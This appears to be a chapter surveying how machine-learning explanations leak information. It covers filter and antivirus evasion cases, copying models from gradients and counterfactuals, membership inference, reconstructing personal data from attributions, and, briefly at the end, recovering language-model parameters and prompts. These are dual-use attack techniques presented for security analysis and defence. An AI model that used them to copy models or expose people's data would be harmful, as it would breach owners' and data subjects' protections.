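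In 2019, two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, copied the classifier in an email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it checked, and the researchers collected these scores to train their copy. The copy showed them which kinds of wording scored well, so they could write messages that would score better. The weakness was later listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

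In the same year, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on machine learning. They switched on detailed logging, which exposed how the product scored files and how it combined the model's output with other checks. Using the logs and an analysis of the software, they found a bias in favour of one harmless program. Malicious files that imitated certain features of that program often passed.

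In the formula for marginal leakage, Proofpoint's scores belong to the prediction output, o, because a score alone doesn't show why the model reached its judgement. But anyone with a large collection of scores can turn them into explanations, as LIME does. Cylance's logs were closer to explanations, since they showed some of the steps between the file and the verdict.

Both incidents show that outputs meant for administrators can reach attackers, through a message header in one case and a setting in a purchased product in the other. Neither included a matched test without the scores or logs, so they don't show how much these outputs helped with evasion.

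### The case for revealing the rule

Secrecy has disadvantages for the decision-maker as well as for the people being judged. Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change their features to get a better decision and the decision-maker plans for this. Researchers in this field usually assume that everyone knows the rule.

Suppose every applicant to the bank is able and willing to raise their score by up to 1 point, and that doing so doesn't make them more likely to repay. The bank wants to lend to people whose score would be at least 0 without these adjustments, so it can publish a pass mark of 1. A creditworthy applicant who starts at 0.4 raises their score to 1 and gets the loan. A riskier applicant who starts at −0.4 can reach only 0.6, so the bank turns them down. Both decisions are right, even though the first applicant gamed the score and the second would have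 if that had been enough to get the loan.

Suppose the bank keeps the new pass mark secret. The applicant at 0.4 still believes the mark is zero, so he changes nothing and gets refused. The bank loses a good customer, and it can't easily fix this by lowering the mark, because the right level depends on what applicants believe. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) makes the general argument that a firm that hides its rule from users also leaves itself not knowing how they will react. If the firm can anticipate users' mistaken beliefs about the rule, it can plan around them.

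Hiding the rule may do more harm when people learn from past decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models university applicants who know previous years' cutoff scores but not the current one, and who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the current rule raises the guaranteed upper limit on the university's mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight applicants give to older rules, or by a factor that depends on how many types of applicant can disguise themselves as the same type. The first factor is ten when γ is 0.9. These are worst-case limits, and a real university might make far fewer mistakes.

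Honest applicants still face a burden when the rule is published. In the example, the applicant at 0.4 is already creditworthy but has to work to gain another 0.6 points to prove it. They at least know what to do, whereas a secret rule may favor people who can afford advisers or repeated applications.

The argument depends on the bank being able to set a pass mark that creditworthy people can reach and others can't. This is plausible for loans if the bank verifies the important entries, but much less plausible for malware. In the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, attackers needed to change fewer than four features on average to get a malicious file through. The makers of legitimate software mostly don't adjust their files to satisfy a detector, so a published rule would help the attackers and hardly anyone else.

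A decision-maker can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) analyses one that publishes a set of possible classifiers, for example by giving a range for each weight, and keeps secret which one it will use. It chooses the classifier and the set together, so that people respond to the public information in ways that keep its decisions accurate. The bank might announce only that debt counts for more than income but less than twice as much.

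The social network X made a partial disclosure of this sort when it released the code of its recommendation system in 2026. Code can show what kinds of signals a system uses, while the weights determine how much each one counts. In August 2026, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, warned that publishing the weights in current use would invite fraud. The strategic classification argument favors publishing them for the sake of ordinary users, who have to guess what the system rewards while professional promoters have the resources to experiment. Those promoters can already publish many posts and count the views, so releasing the weights adds risk only to the extent that it reveals more than such experiments do.

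## Copying a model from its explanations

An applicant who wants to game the loan scorer needs only one set of figures that will pass. Someone with a copy can test any number of applications without the bank noticing, or sell the copy as a rival service. Researchers call copying a model "model extraction", but they use the term for results of very different strength.

### Four kinds of success

A competitor may only want a copy that does the job as well as the original, without paying for the data and the training. That copy has to match the original's task accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. An attacker who plans to evade the original needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning that it makes the same decisions as the original, including the same mistakes. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) calls the first aim theft and the second reconnaissance.

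Two equally accurate models can disagree often. If each misclassifies 10 percent of applicants, they may differ on as many as 20 percent. In one test by Aïvodji and colleagues, on records used to predict reoffending, the copy was right 65.0 percent of the time and the original 66.3 percent, yet they disagreed on 15 percent of the people.

Functional equivalence is stricter than high fidelity. It requires the copy to give the same output as the original for every possible input, whereas researchers usually measure fidelity on a sample of inputs. A copy could match the bank's model on every applicant in the sample and still lack a rule that applies only to unusual cases.

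The strictest form of copying is exact parameter recovery, where the attacker obtains the numbers inside the model. But different parameters can produce the same function. For example, doubling every number in the bank's formula changes no decision, and reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes no output. An attacker who sees only outputs can't tell such versions apart and rarely needs to.

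### Reconstructing the loan scorer

The bank's formula, f = 2a − 3b + 0.5c − 1, has three weights and a constant. The gradient for the refused applicant, at (1, 1, 2), gives the weights but omits the constant, because the constant does not affect how the score changes. If the bank also discloses the applicant's score of −1, the copier can deduce that the constant is −1, since the weighted inputs, 2 − 3 + 1, add up to zero. If the bank discloses only the refusal, the copier learns that the constant is negative but needs further decisions to narrow it down.

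Without any explanation, the copier can recover the whole formula from the scores of four well-chosen applications. An application of (0, 0, 0) scores −1, which is the constant. Applications with one feature set to 1 and the others to 0 score 1, −4 and −0.5, and subtracting the constant from each score gives the weights. Four applications with the same number of years in the job, for example, would not be enough, because the copier could not separate the effect of those years from the constant.

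The nearest counterfactual reveals almost as much as the gradient, even if the bank never discloses a score. It is at about (1.151, 0.774, 2.038), which differs from the application by about (0.151, −0.226, 0.038). Those changes are in the ratio 2 : −3 : 0.5, the same as the weights. The counterfactual also lies on the decision boundary, which fixes the constant relative to the weights. A copier who uses 1, −1.5 and 0.25 as the weights gets a constant of −0.5, which gives the bank's formula with every number halved. This copy makes the same decision about everyone, although its scores are half the size.

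*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one exact counterfactual is enough to copy any linear classifier, however many features it has, if the service uses a smooth measure of distance such as straight-line distance. The result also covers logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, because its decision boundary is flat too.

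Other measures of distance reveal less per counterfactual. Suppose the bank adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature and minimises the total. The nearest counterfactual then changes only the feature with the largest weight, so the bank tells the applicant to cut their debt to £13,300. This gives the copier one point on the boundary and shows that debt has the largest weight, but it doesn't give the size of any weight. Otto and colleagues show that when the model has p features, p + 1 well-chosen counterfactuals are enough to copy it. The bank's model has three features, so four are enough.

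A service can also return robust counterfactuals, which go a little past the boundary so that the advice still works if the applicant's figures shift slightly. This doubles the number of queries needed to copy the model, because the copier also needs the model's decision for each starting point. But even with both precautions, copying a model with 20 features takes only 42 queries, which would be little protection for a bank that answers thousands of applicants.

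These proofs assume that the service always finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that features can take any value. Real services round their figures and avoid suggesting changes that people can't make, but neither does much to hide a formula this simple. From counterfactual figures rounded to two decimal places, the copier would estimate the weights as 2, −3.07 and 0.53. If the bank never suggested a change to years in the job, one counterfactual would show only the relative weights of income and debt. The copier could then work out the missing weight from a second counterfactual, for someone with a different number of years in the job.

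Some copiers can't choose the applications and have only other people's decision letters. Otto and colleagues worked out what such letters imply about a linear model. If the bank refuses two applicants, it must also refuse anyone whose figures lie on the straight line between them. If it approves one applicant and refuses another, it must refuse anyone beyond the refused applicant on the line from the approved one. If a letter includes a counterfactual, anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. The copier can therefore predict some new decisions with certainty before recovering any of the model's weights.

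### Gradients of neural networks

A single gradient is not enough to copy a neural network. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, analysed one of the simplest cases, a two-layer network of the form

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0), summed over i = 1 to h

The input x has d features. Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of them, Aᵢ · x, and applies a ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by wᵢ and adds the results.

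While the same units stay on, the network behaves like the loan scorer and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses the point where one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights, wᵢAᵢ, or by their negative. An attacker can therefore isolate a hidden unit by comparing the gradients on the two sides of its switch. Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can use this to build a functionally equivalent network, with high probability, using on the order of h log h queries that each return the gradient and the output.

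With outputs alone, the attacker needs at least order dh queries, because the network has dh + h parameters and each output is only one number. A gradient is d numbers, so access to gradients cuts the number of queries by roughly a factor of d, which is several hundred for even a very small image.

The theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and no constants inside the units. It requires the weight lists Aᵢ to be linearly independent, meaning no list is a weighted sum of the others, so the network can't have more hidden units than input features. It also assumes that each list has length 1 and that no two are parallel, but this excludes no further networks because any such network can be rewritten to satisfy both assumptions. The attacker must be able to submit any input and receive exact gradients, even for inputs that are extremely close together. Milli and colleagues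 left open whether the result extends to networks with another layer.

For more realistic networks, they used a simpler method without guarantees. They trained one copy to match the target's gradients and outputs on a set of images, and another copy of the same design to match only the outputs. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the first copy of a small convolutional network (a common design for images) reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while the copy trained only on outputs needed 1,000 queries.

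The reduction in queries depended mainly on the target model's complexity. Copying a one-layer network took one gradient query instead of 784 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, copying the small convolutional network took 100 instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75 percent accuracy only about tenfold.

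These comparisons differ only in whether the gradient is provided, so they measure well how much more it leaks under this method of copying. However, they count requests, and a gradient for one MNIST image has at least 784 numbers, while an ordinary prediction has at most ten probabilities. A limit on requests would count both the same.

Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no real digits and sent random noise. The copy of the convolutional network reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71 percent after 10,000 output queries. Gradients helped less when the attacker chose an unsuitable architecture for the copy, and they made little difference when Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

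Later attacks trained copies to reproduce heat maps as well as predictions. Oksuz and colleagues single out one of these, DTMEA, because it cleanly compares using both with using predictions alone. Adding heat maps raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. In a similar attack on models that classify chemical compounds, explanations raised fidelity by 11.59 points in one test, though the gain varied with the model and the explanation method.

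### Copying without any data

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a second network, called a generator, to invent them. The generator learns to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree, since these are the most useful for improving the copy. To train the generator, the attacker must know how small changes to an invented image would change the target's output. Earlier attacks estimated this with extra queries, but a gradient explanation provides it directly.

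Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021) built MEGEX, an attack based on this idea. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the version published in 2024 produced a copy with 81.13 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.5 million queries, while a closely matched attack without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61 percent.

Most of this eightfold saving comes from having an exact gradient. Skipping the extra queries saves little, because in the 2021 design it only cuts each round of training from seven queries to six.

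The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the 2021 experiments, Miura and colleagues reached 92.3 percent on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, against 80.6 percent for the earlier attack. But the earlier attack's developers had reported 88.1 percent for it, which would reduce the gap from 11.7 points to 4.2. With a different training objective, both attacks finished at 72.1 percent. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, both reached 92.5 percent after two million queries. Even 2.5 million queries is far more than most services would answer for one customer without noticing.

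Services also rarely show raw gradients. In a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai note that services often modify explanations to make them easier to read, and they tested the attack on integrated gradients. Oksuz and colleagues report that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad helped the attack on pictures of clothing and house numbers, but helped less on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, even with the settings that gave the clearest pictures. Making gradients easier to read may therefore weaken an attack, but services can't rely on it as a defense.

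### Copies trained on counterfactuals

A lender is more likely to return counterfactuals than gradients, because applicants can act on counterfactuals. In the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, the attacker submits a set of records and trains a copy of the model on the records and their counterfactuals. Each request supplies one example from each side of the decision boundary, so the training set is balanced even if the service refuses nearly everyone.

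Their main target was a small neural network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the copy's fidelity in percent:

| What the attacker had | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 89 | 94–95 |
| How common each value of each feature is | 86 | 93 |
| Only the range of possible values | 82 | 84–86 |

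Knowing the target's design made little difference. Receiving several varied counterfactuals per query raised the copy's fidelity further, so following Wachter and colleagues' advice to offer people a choice of counterfactuals also makes copying easier.

A copy trained on predictions alone had a fidelity of only 81.3 percent after 8,059 queries with real records. This baseline looks weak because it was 76.06 percent accurate, and about 76 percent of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less. The copy may have learned little more than to give everyone the more common answer. On the reoffending records, the same kind of baseline had a fidelity of 71 to 85 percent, depending on the design of the copy. The experiment shows that 1,000 counterfactuals are enough to make a good copy of a small network, but it probably exaggerates how much worse an attacker would do without them.

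Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples also puts the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the attacker trains a copy of the loan scorer on the refused applicant, who scores −1, and the counterfactual, which scores 0. Learning algorithms tend to put the boundary about halfway between examples with opposite labels, so the copy's boundary would fall near −0.5. The copy would then approve applicants scoring between about −0.5 and 0, whom the bank would refuse.

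Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, correct this by requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. The two points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, at similar distances from it, so a boundary halfway between them is about right. They proved that for a linear model, one such pair is enough to make a copy that agrees with the original 100 percent of the time. On neural networks trained with credit and housing data, their method did best when queries were few, but the differences between methods shrank as queries increased, because many ordinary predictions are enough to train a good copy.

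The method depends on the service telling approved applicants what would get them refused, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, studied the more typical service that gives counterfactuals only to people it turns down. Their attack trains the copy to treat a counterfactual as a point near the boundary, not as a clear approval. On all four real datasets they tried, it produced more faithful copies than Aïvodji and colleagues' method.

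They also worked out how quickly a copy can improve. The line from an applicant to the nearest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each counterfactual reveals a flat surface that just touches the boundary. If the region of approved applicants is convex, meaning that it has no dents, these surfaces enclose it in a many-sided shape called a polytope. With more counterfactuals, the polytope fits the region more closely. For a smooth boundary, d features and a large number n of randomly chosen queries, the expected share of inputs on which the copy is wrong shrinks in proportion to

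n^(−2/(d − 1))

Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features, 32 times as many with 11, and about 1,000 times as many with 21. This is much less alarming than the linear case, where a single counterfactual is enough to copy the model, and the result covers only convex regions. Non-convex regions are harder to copy, although Dissanayake and Dutta derived weaker, probabilistic guarantees for ReLU networks.

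Copying a model can also help the people it assesses. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that applicants could pool their counterfactuals, build a rough copy of the model and check their chances before applying. In some countries, applying for a credit card lowers the applicant's credit score even if the application is rejected.

### Exact copies of decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one feature, such as whether an applicant's debt is above £12,000. The tests divide the space of applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, but its decisions also form boxes, so a single, perhaps very large, tree can reproduce them.

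In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) showed that exact counterfactuals are enough to copy such models perfectly. The nearest counterfactual to any point lies just across a boundary between two boxes, so it reveals where the model makes a cut. The attacker divides the space there and examines each part in the same way. If the service finds no counterfactual in a part, everyone in that part must get the same decision. The attack ends when this is true of every part, so the attacker knows that the copy makes the same decision as the original for every input, which isn't certain for a trained copy.

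In the worst case, the number of queries can grow very quickly with the number of features. A model with ten cut-offs on each of two features can divide applicants into 121 boxes, and the attacker may have to examine every one. With ten cut-offs on each of five features, there can be 161,051 boxes. Khouna and colleagues compared their method with an attacker who already knows the model, and proved that no attack that repeatedly divides the space can do better on this comparison in the worst case.

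Ordinary models were much easier to copy. In tests on credit, income, education and criminal justice data, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, the earlier exact attack on decision trees. PathFinding uses no counterfactuals, but it needs the service to identify which leaf of the tree each input reaches. Because the two attacks use different information, the comparison shows that the new attack is efficient but not how much the counterfactuals contribute. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests are highly redundant.

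The attack requires the service to return the provably nearest counterfactual every time and to search only within a region the attacker specifies. A lender that lets applicants rule out changes they can't make offers a limited form of this restricted search, but few lenders would let one person repeatedly set a precise range for every feature.

Less exact counterfactuals would remove the guarantee of a perfect copy, but they might still allow a good one. Khouna and colleagues also ran the attacks of Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, using either approximate counterfactuals from a standard tool or the true nearest ones from another. Both attacks produced more faithful copies with the approximate counterfactuals. These were more varied and did not all lie right beside the boundary, which probably made them more useful as training examples.

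### Comparing the attacks and applying them to real services

The headline figures for these attacks can't be used to rank them, because they measure different things and a copy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Milli and colleagues report 95 percent accuracy for a copy on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify. Aïvodji and colleagues report 93 percent agreement with a target that was itself only 85 percent accurate. The polytope result of Dissanayake and Dutta concerns points spread evenly over the whole input space, including combinations of features that no real person has.

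Query counts are also hard to compare, because a single counterfactual for a random forest may require the service to solve a large optimisation problem. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, with and without the explanation, so that readers can see how closely the copy matches the original and how many fewer queries the attacker needs with the explanation.

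How much explanations appear to help an attacker also depends on the baseline attack. Magara and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations added nothing on average once an attacker made proper use of its own data. This need not hold for gradients and counterfactuals, but apart from Milli and colleagues and a few others, researchers have rarely compared attacks using these explanations with the best available attack without them.

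The proofs of exact recovery also cover only simple models, namely linear classifiers, decision trees and forests, and networks with one hidden layer. The advantage of gradients shrank as Milli and colleagues moved to larger networks. In 2024, researchers recovered one layer of a commercial language model, but from its token probabilities rather than gradients or counterfactuals.

Simple models that one counterfactual can expose are still common where model owners face the most pressure to explain their decisions. Otto and colleagues point out that banking and data protection rules requiring transparency and documentation encourage lenders to use linear models, because people can understand them.

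## Recovering personal data from explanations

Besides helping someone copy the bank's model, explanations can expose the people whose data the bank holds. An explanation might show that a particular past borrower's record was among those the bank used to fit its scorer. Each explanation also describes a new applicant, so a stranger who gets hold of it might work out that applicant's income and debts. This can happen even if the bank never trains a model on the application.

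Oksuz and colleagues separate the two because a defence against one may not prevent the other. For example, differential privacy can limit how much any past borrower's record affects the scorer, but the new applicant's report would still describe that applicant.

Membership of a training set can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone whose record is in the training data has diabetes. The problem is older than machine learning explanations. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) cites a 2008 attack that inferred whether a person's DNA was in pooled genetic data that US health agencies had released.

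### Why training records get different explanations

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a model is usually more confident about them than about similar new records. When a model is confident, a small change to one feature hardly alters its prediction. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that training records should therefore have smaller gradients.

Suppose the bank turns its score into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and explains that probability with its gradient, which is p(1 − p) times the weights. For an applicant exactly on the boundary, p is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.75, 0.125). For an applicant who scores −3, p is about 0.05 and the gradient shrinks to about (0.09, −0.14, 0.02). The gradient therefore reveals how confident the model was, even if the bank discloses the refusal but not the probability.

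Shokri and colleagues calculated how widely each gradient's entries were spread around their average (the variance). They guessed that a record was in the training data if this variance fell below a threshold. An attacker can set the threshold by training "shadow models" on similar data, since the attacker knows which records those models were trained on.

The attack would fail on the bank's own scorer. With only four parameters, the scorer can't memorise individual borrowers, so those in its training data would be no further from the boundary than anyone else. Experiments by Shokri and colleagues support this. They tested equal numbers of training records and other records, so guessing would be right half the time. The gradient attack did better than guessing on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models classified their training records almost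 perfectly but got only 75 and 52 percent of new records right. On census records and the records of diabetic patients, which have far fewer features, the models did about as well on new records as on old ones, and no attack did better than guessing. The gradient attack also failed on small photographs, even though those models had overfitted badly, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

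An attacker who already had the model's probabilities gained nothing from the gradient. Combining sources of information did no better than using the strongest one alone. So in these tests, the gradient was a risk mainly for a service that hides its probabilities but explains its decisions.

Attacks using LIME and SmoothGrad explanations did no better than guessing. The evidence on LIME is thin because each explanation took several seconds to compute, so the test used models trained on only 1,000 records. In this smaller test, the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data. Shokri and colleagues suspect that the altered inputs these methods rely on are unlike the training data, so the explanations describe the model where its behaviour is more or less arbitrary. If that is right, the privacy comes from a defect in the explanations, because a faithful explanation of a model that has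 memorised a record should reflect the memorisation.

### Distance to the counterfactual

A counterfactual measures more directly how far a record is from the boundary. For the refused loan applicant, the distance is 1/√13.25, or about 0.27 units. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) built membership attacks on this distance, assuming the attacker sees only one counterfactual per person. The stronger attack uses shadow models to estimate how far away a person's counterfactual would be if that person were not in the training data, then checks whether the actual distance fits that estimate.

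They tested it on neural networks with three ways of finding counterfactuals: a gradient search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, a random search, and a generative model meant to produce realistic people. The table gives the percentage of training records that the attack found while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other records. Guessing would find 1 percent. The figure in brackets is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing would give 0.5.

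| Data | Gradient search | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 1.35 (0.583) | 3.72 (0.503) | 5.13 (0.679) |
| Census income | 1.58 (0.499) | 0.95 (0.510) | 1.34 (0.507) |
| Diabetic patients | 1.13 (0.505) | 1.59 (0.505) | No counterfactuals found |

Most of these results are close to chance. The best one also contradicts the theory behind the attack, because training records were closer to their counterfactuals than other records were. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that generative models tend to produce examples near the records they learned from. The leak may therefore have come from the tool that generated the explanations, in which case protecting the classifier alone would not have stopped it.

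The counterfactual attack did better on artificial data with thousands of features than on the real datasets, which had fewer than 50. On the artificial data, it beat attacks that use the model's error on each record. Those attacks need the model's probabilities and each record's correct answer, while the counterfactual attack needs neither.

### Why averages hide the people most at risk

On the home equity data with random search, the attack found nearly four times as many training records as guessing would when limited to few false alarms. Its AUC was still only 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because AUC averages over everyone and a few confident identifications barely change it.

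The people whose risk an average hides are often unusual, since a model is more likely to memorise a record that doesn't fit a general pattern. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that targets only the records likely to be vulnerable. A high success rate for an attack like this means little unless readers also know what share of people it applies to.

The rarer training records are among the attacker's candidates, the lower the attack's false-positive rate needs to be. At the best rates in the table, 84 percent of the flagged records would be training records if half of the candidates were. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were training records, the attack would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag 99. If it still correctly flagged five but had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about ten, so about a third of the flagged records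 would be training records.

### How much the explanation contributes

Liu and colleagues used the stricter rate of one in a thousand. Adding explanations to an existing attack on image classifiers had made almost no difference, so they designed one that uses explanations to choose which pixels to remove. The attacker removes the most important pixels first, or the least important first, and records how the model's confidence falls. The researchers expected a model to rely more on the key features of images it had trained on, so that removing those features would lower its confidence more than it would for other images. The difference appeared even among images that the model classified with almost no error, where attacks based on the error can't distinguish training images from others.

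These are their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Ranges cover seven explanation methods:

| Attack | Training images found, % | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack, model outputs only | 0.5 | 0.718 |
| New attack, no explanations | 3.9 | 0.935 |
| New attack, explanations of the attacker's own model | 2.2–3.7 | 0.915–0.931 |
| New attack, explanations of the target | 4.3–5.2 | 0.932–0.940 |

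Liu and colleagues' version of the attack without explanations grouped neighbouring pixels by similarity and removed some of the groups. This alone raised the share of training images found from 0.5 to 3.9 percent, so most of the improvement came from querying the model repeatedly with altered images. The target's explanations added 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points and barely changed the AUC. Explanations of the attacker's own model, which produced the AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 that Oksuz and colleagues quote, gave worse results than using no explanations.

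Explanations helped the attack more on another collection, CINIC-10, where it found 0.5 percent of the training images without them and 1.8 to 2.2 percent with them. LIME and SmoothGrad were among the methods that helped, so the earlier failure to beat guessing with them was partly due to the attack used. SmoothGrad, which scored best on a test of how accurately an explanation identifies the important pixels, also leaked slightly more than the other methods on most collections.

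An explanation method's name may be a poor guide to its risk. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz et al., 2026) compared 15 explanation methods and found that leakage depended more directly on properties such as how sensitive an explanation is to small changes in the input and how many features it leaves at or near zero.

### Explanations that return training records

Membership inference attacks rely on indirect signs that a record was in the training data, but an explanation based on influence functions can show the attacker the training records themselves. If a bank explained each loan decision by showing the applicant the records of the five past borrowers who most affected the decision, it would be disclosing those borrowers' files, and an attacker would not have to worry about false positives.

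Explanations that list influential training records also give a simple test of whether a record was in the training data, because a training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record. Shokri and colleagues submitted each training record to a logistic regression model and checked whether it appeared in its own explanation. When the service returned the five most influential records, the test exposed 21 percent of the training records in a census dataset, 24 percent in a dataset of dog and fish pictures, and 63 percent in a dataset of diabetic patients. When the service returned only the most influential record, the test still exposed 10, 16 and 33 percent, respectively.

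The risk varied between groups. Children under ten made up 0.2 percent of the patients, and with five records returned, the test exposed all of them. In the census data, it exposed 40 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander people, about twice the overall rate, but it exposed Black people slightly less often than average and hardly any people under 20. Very few people in either of these last two groups earned over $50,000, the outcome the model was predicting, so their records fitted a pattern that the model could learn without memorising anyone. Some of the groups are tiny, and Shokri and colleagues call the findings preliminary. But one purpose of explanations is to help minorities detect unfair treatment, and in these tests the explanations put some minorities at greater risk of exposure than other people.

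An attacker who starts with no training records can also try to recover the whole training set. Random queries work badly because a few unusual records influence predictions for almost any input, so the explanations return the same records repeatedly. Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that searches for inputs where the records already found have no influence. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 dog and fish pictures, in the compressed form that the model used. On the census and patient data, it recovered less than 5 percent of 2,000 records, because the number of features limits how many it can find. Resubmitting each recovered record as a new query worked better on those two datasets, but it could not reach about three-quarters of the census records, which never appeared as an explanation for any other record.

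These models were small, and computing exact influence meant retraining the model once for every training record. Few public services are likely to offer similar explanations. Developers and auditors are more likely to see them, so the practical question is whether they are also entitled to see the training records.

### Summary models

Naretto and colleagues found that a simple model that summarises a complex one can expose the training records more than the complex model does. They train a separate membership attack against each model, then subtract the success of the attack on the complex model from the success of the attack on the simple one. A positive difference means that the simple model exposes more.

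TREPAN, one method that Oksuz and colleagues study, summarizes a complex model as a decision tree. It adds examples to the original training data, labels everything with the complex model's answers and fits a tree to the result. According to Oksuz and colleagues, leakage from summaries rises with overfitting and with how closely the summary matches the complex model. For instance, a deep tree might contain a branch that fits only one unusual borrower.

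The comparison does not always give the attacker the same kind of information from both models. The summary may return confidence scores, which the attack can use, when the complex model returns only labels. An organisation deciding whether to publish would want to count that extra exposure, but it comes from the scores as well as the tree. Naretto and colleagues also measure success by accuracy, precision and recall, without fixing a low false-positive rate, so the differences they report are weak evidence about the few people most at risk.

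### Working out an applicant's details from a report

If the refused applicant from the loan example posted the bank's attributions of 2, −3 and 1 online, a stranger who knew the model's weights could work out the applicant's finances. With a baseline of zero, each attribution is a weight times one of the applicant's values. Dividing by the weights, 2, −3 and 0.5, gives 1, 1 and 2, which correspond to an income of £20,000, debts of £20,000 and two years in the job. The applicant could safely post the gradient, because it reveals only the bank's formula.

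SHAP values make the calculation only slightly harder. They compare each feature's value with an average, so the attacker must also know the averages. Two made-up applications that differ in every feature are enough to work out both the weights and the averages. Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, proved that an attacker can use exact Shapley values to recover the input to a linear regression model without error.

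For more complex models, the relationship between inputs and Shapley values is less simple, and commercial services usually return approximate values, so the attack by Luo and colleagues learns the relationship from examples. Oksuz and colleagues report that neural networks were generally the most vulnerable of the four kinds of model tested, and that the attack recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones. The loan scorer suggests why important features are easier to recover. If the weight on years in the job were zero, its contribution would be zero for every applicant, and the report would reveal nothing about how long any of them had worked. The details that decided an application are therefore the easiest to recover, and the applicant most needs those same details explained.

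### Faces and hidden attributes

A heat map for a photograph also describes the input, because it shows where the important parts are. Zhao and colleagues attacked emotion classifiers with a network that rebuilt faces from the model's prediction and a heat map. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the reconstructions were better when the network kept the map's two-dimensional layout instead of flattening it into a list. The reconstructions improved again when the service supplied a separate map for each possible emotion, since each map highlights different parts of the face.

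Similarity scores can overstate or understate the harm. A reconstruction may score high because it gets the background right, or score low and still be recognisable as a particular person. Oksuz and colleagues recommend also testing whether the reconstruction identifies anyone, as Zhao and colleagues did. The same concern applies to language models, where researchers have recovered prompts from activations.

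An attacker may want only one fact about a person. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained classifiers to infer attributes such as race or sex from explanations. In one test, the model's inputs included the attribute, and its entry in the explanation was enough to infer it. In the other, they removed the attribute from both the training data and the input, but the attack still worked because other features were correlated with it. For example, if women in a bank's data had spent fewer years in their current jobs on average, that feature's contribution would be a clue to an applicant's sex.

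Across four datasets and four types of model, attacks using explanations did better than attacks using predictions, and using both did not consistently help. This is good evidence that explanations reveal more about these attributes than predictions do, but weaker evidence of harm to a particular person, because the comparison should include everything else the attacker knows. If two-thirds of the applicants are men, always guessing "man" is right two-thirds of the time. An attacker who has the application form can also make a guess from the features that correlate with the attribute. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing such attacks with both baselines. The explanation is likely to matter most when the attacker has the report but not the form, as in the attack by Luo and colleagues.

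## What the internal signals of language models reveal

Like the bank, the developer of a language model needs to protect parameters, training data and other people's inputs. The inputs are prompts, which may contain a user's private documents or an operator's confidential instructions to a chatbot. Researchers have recovered some parameters from token probabilities, and whole prompts from activations. They have done much less work on what feature dictionaries, attribution graphs and published charts reveal.

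### Parameters from token probabilities

The last layer of a language model turns a list of activations into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The smallest model in Meta's LLaMA family, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 logits therefore can't vary independently, and the pattern they follow reveals the width.

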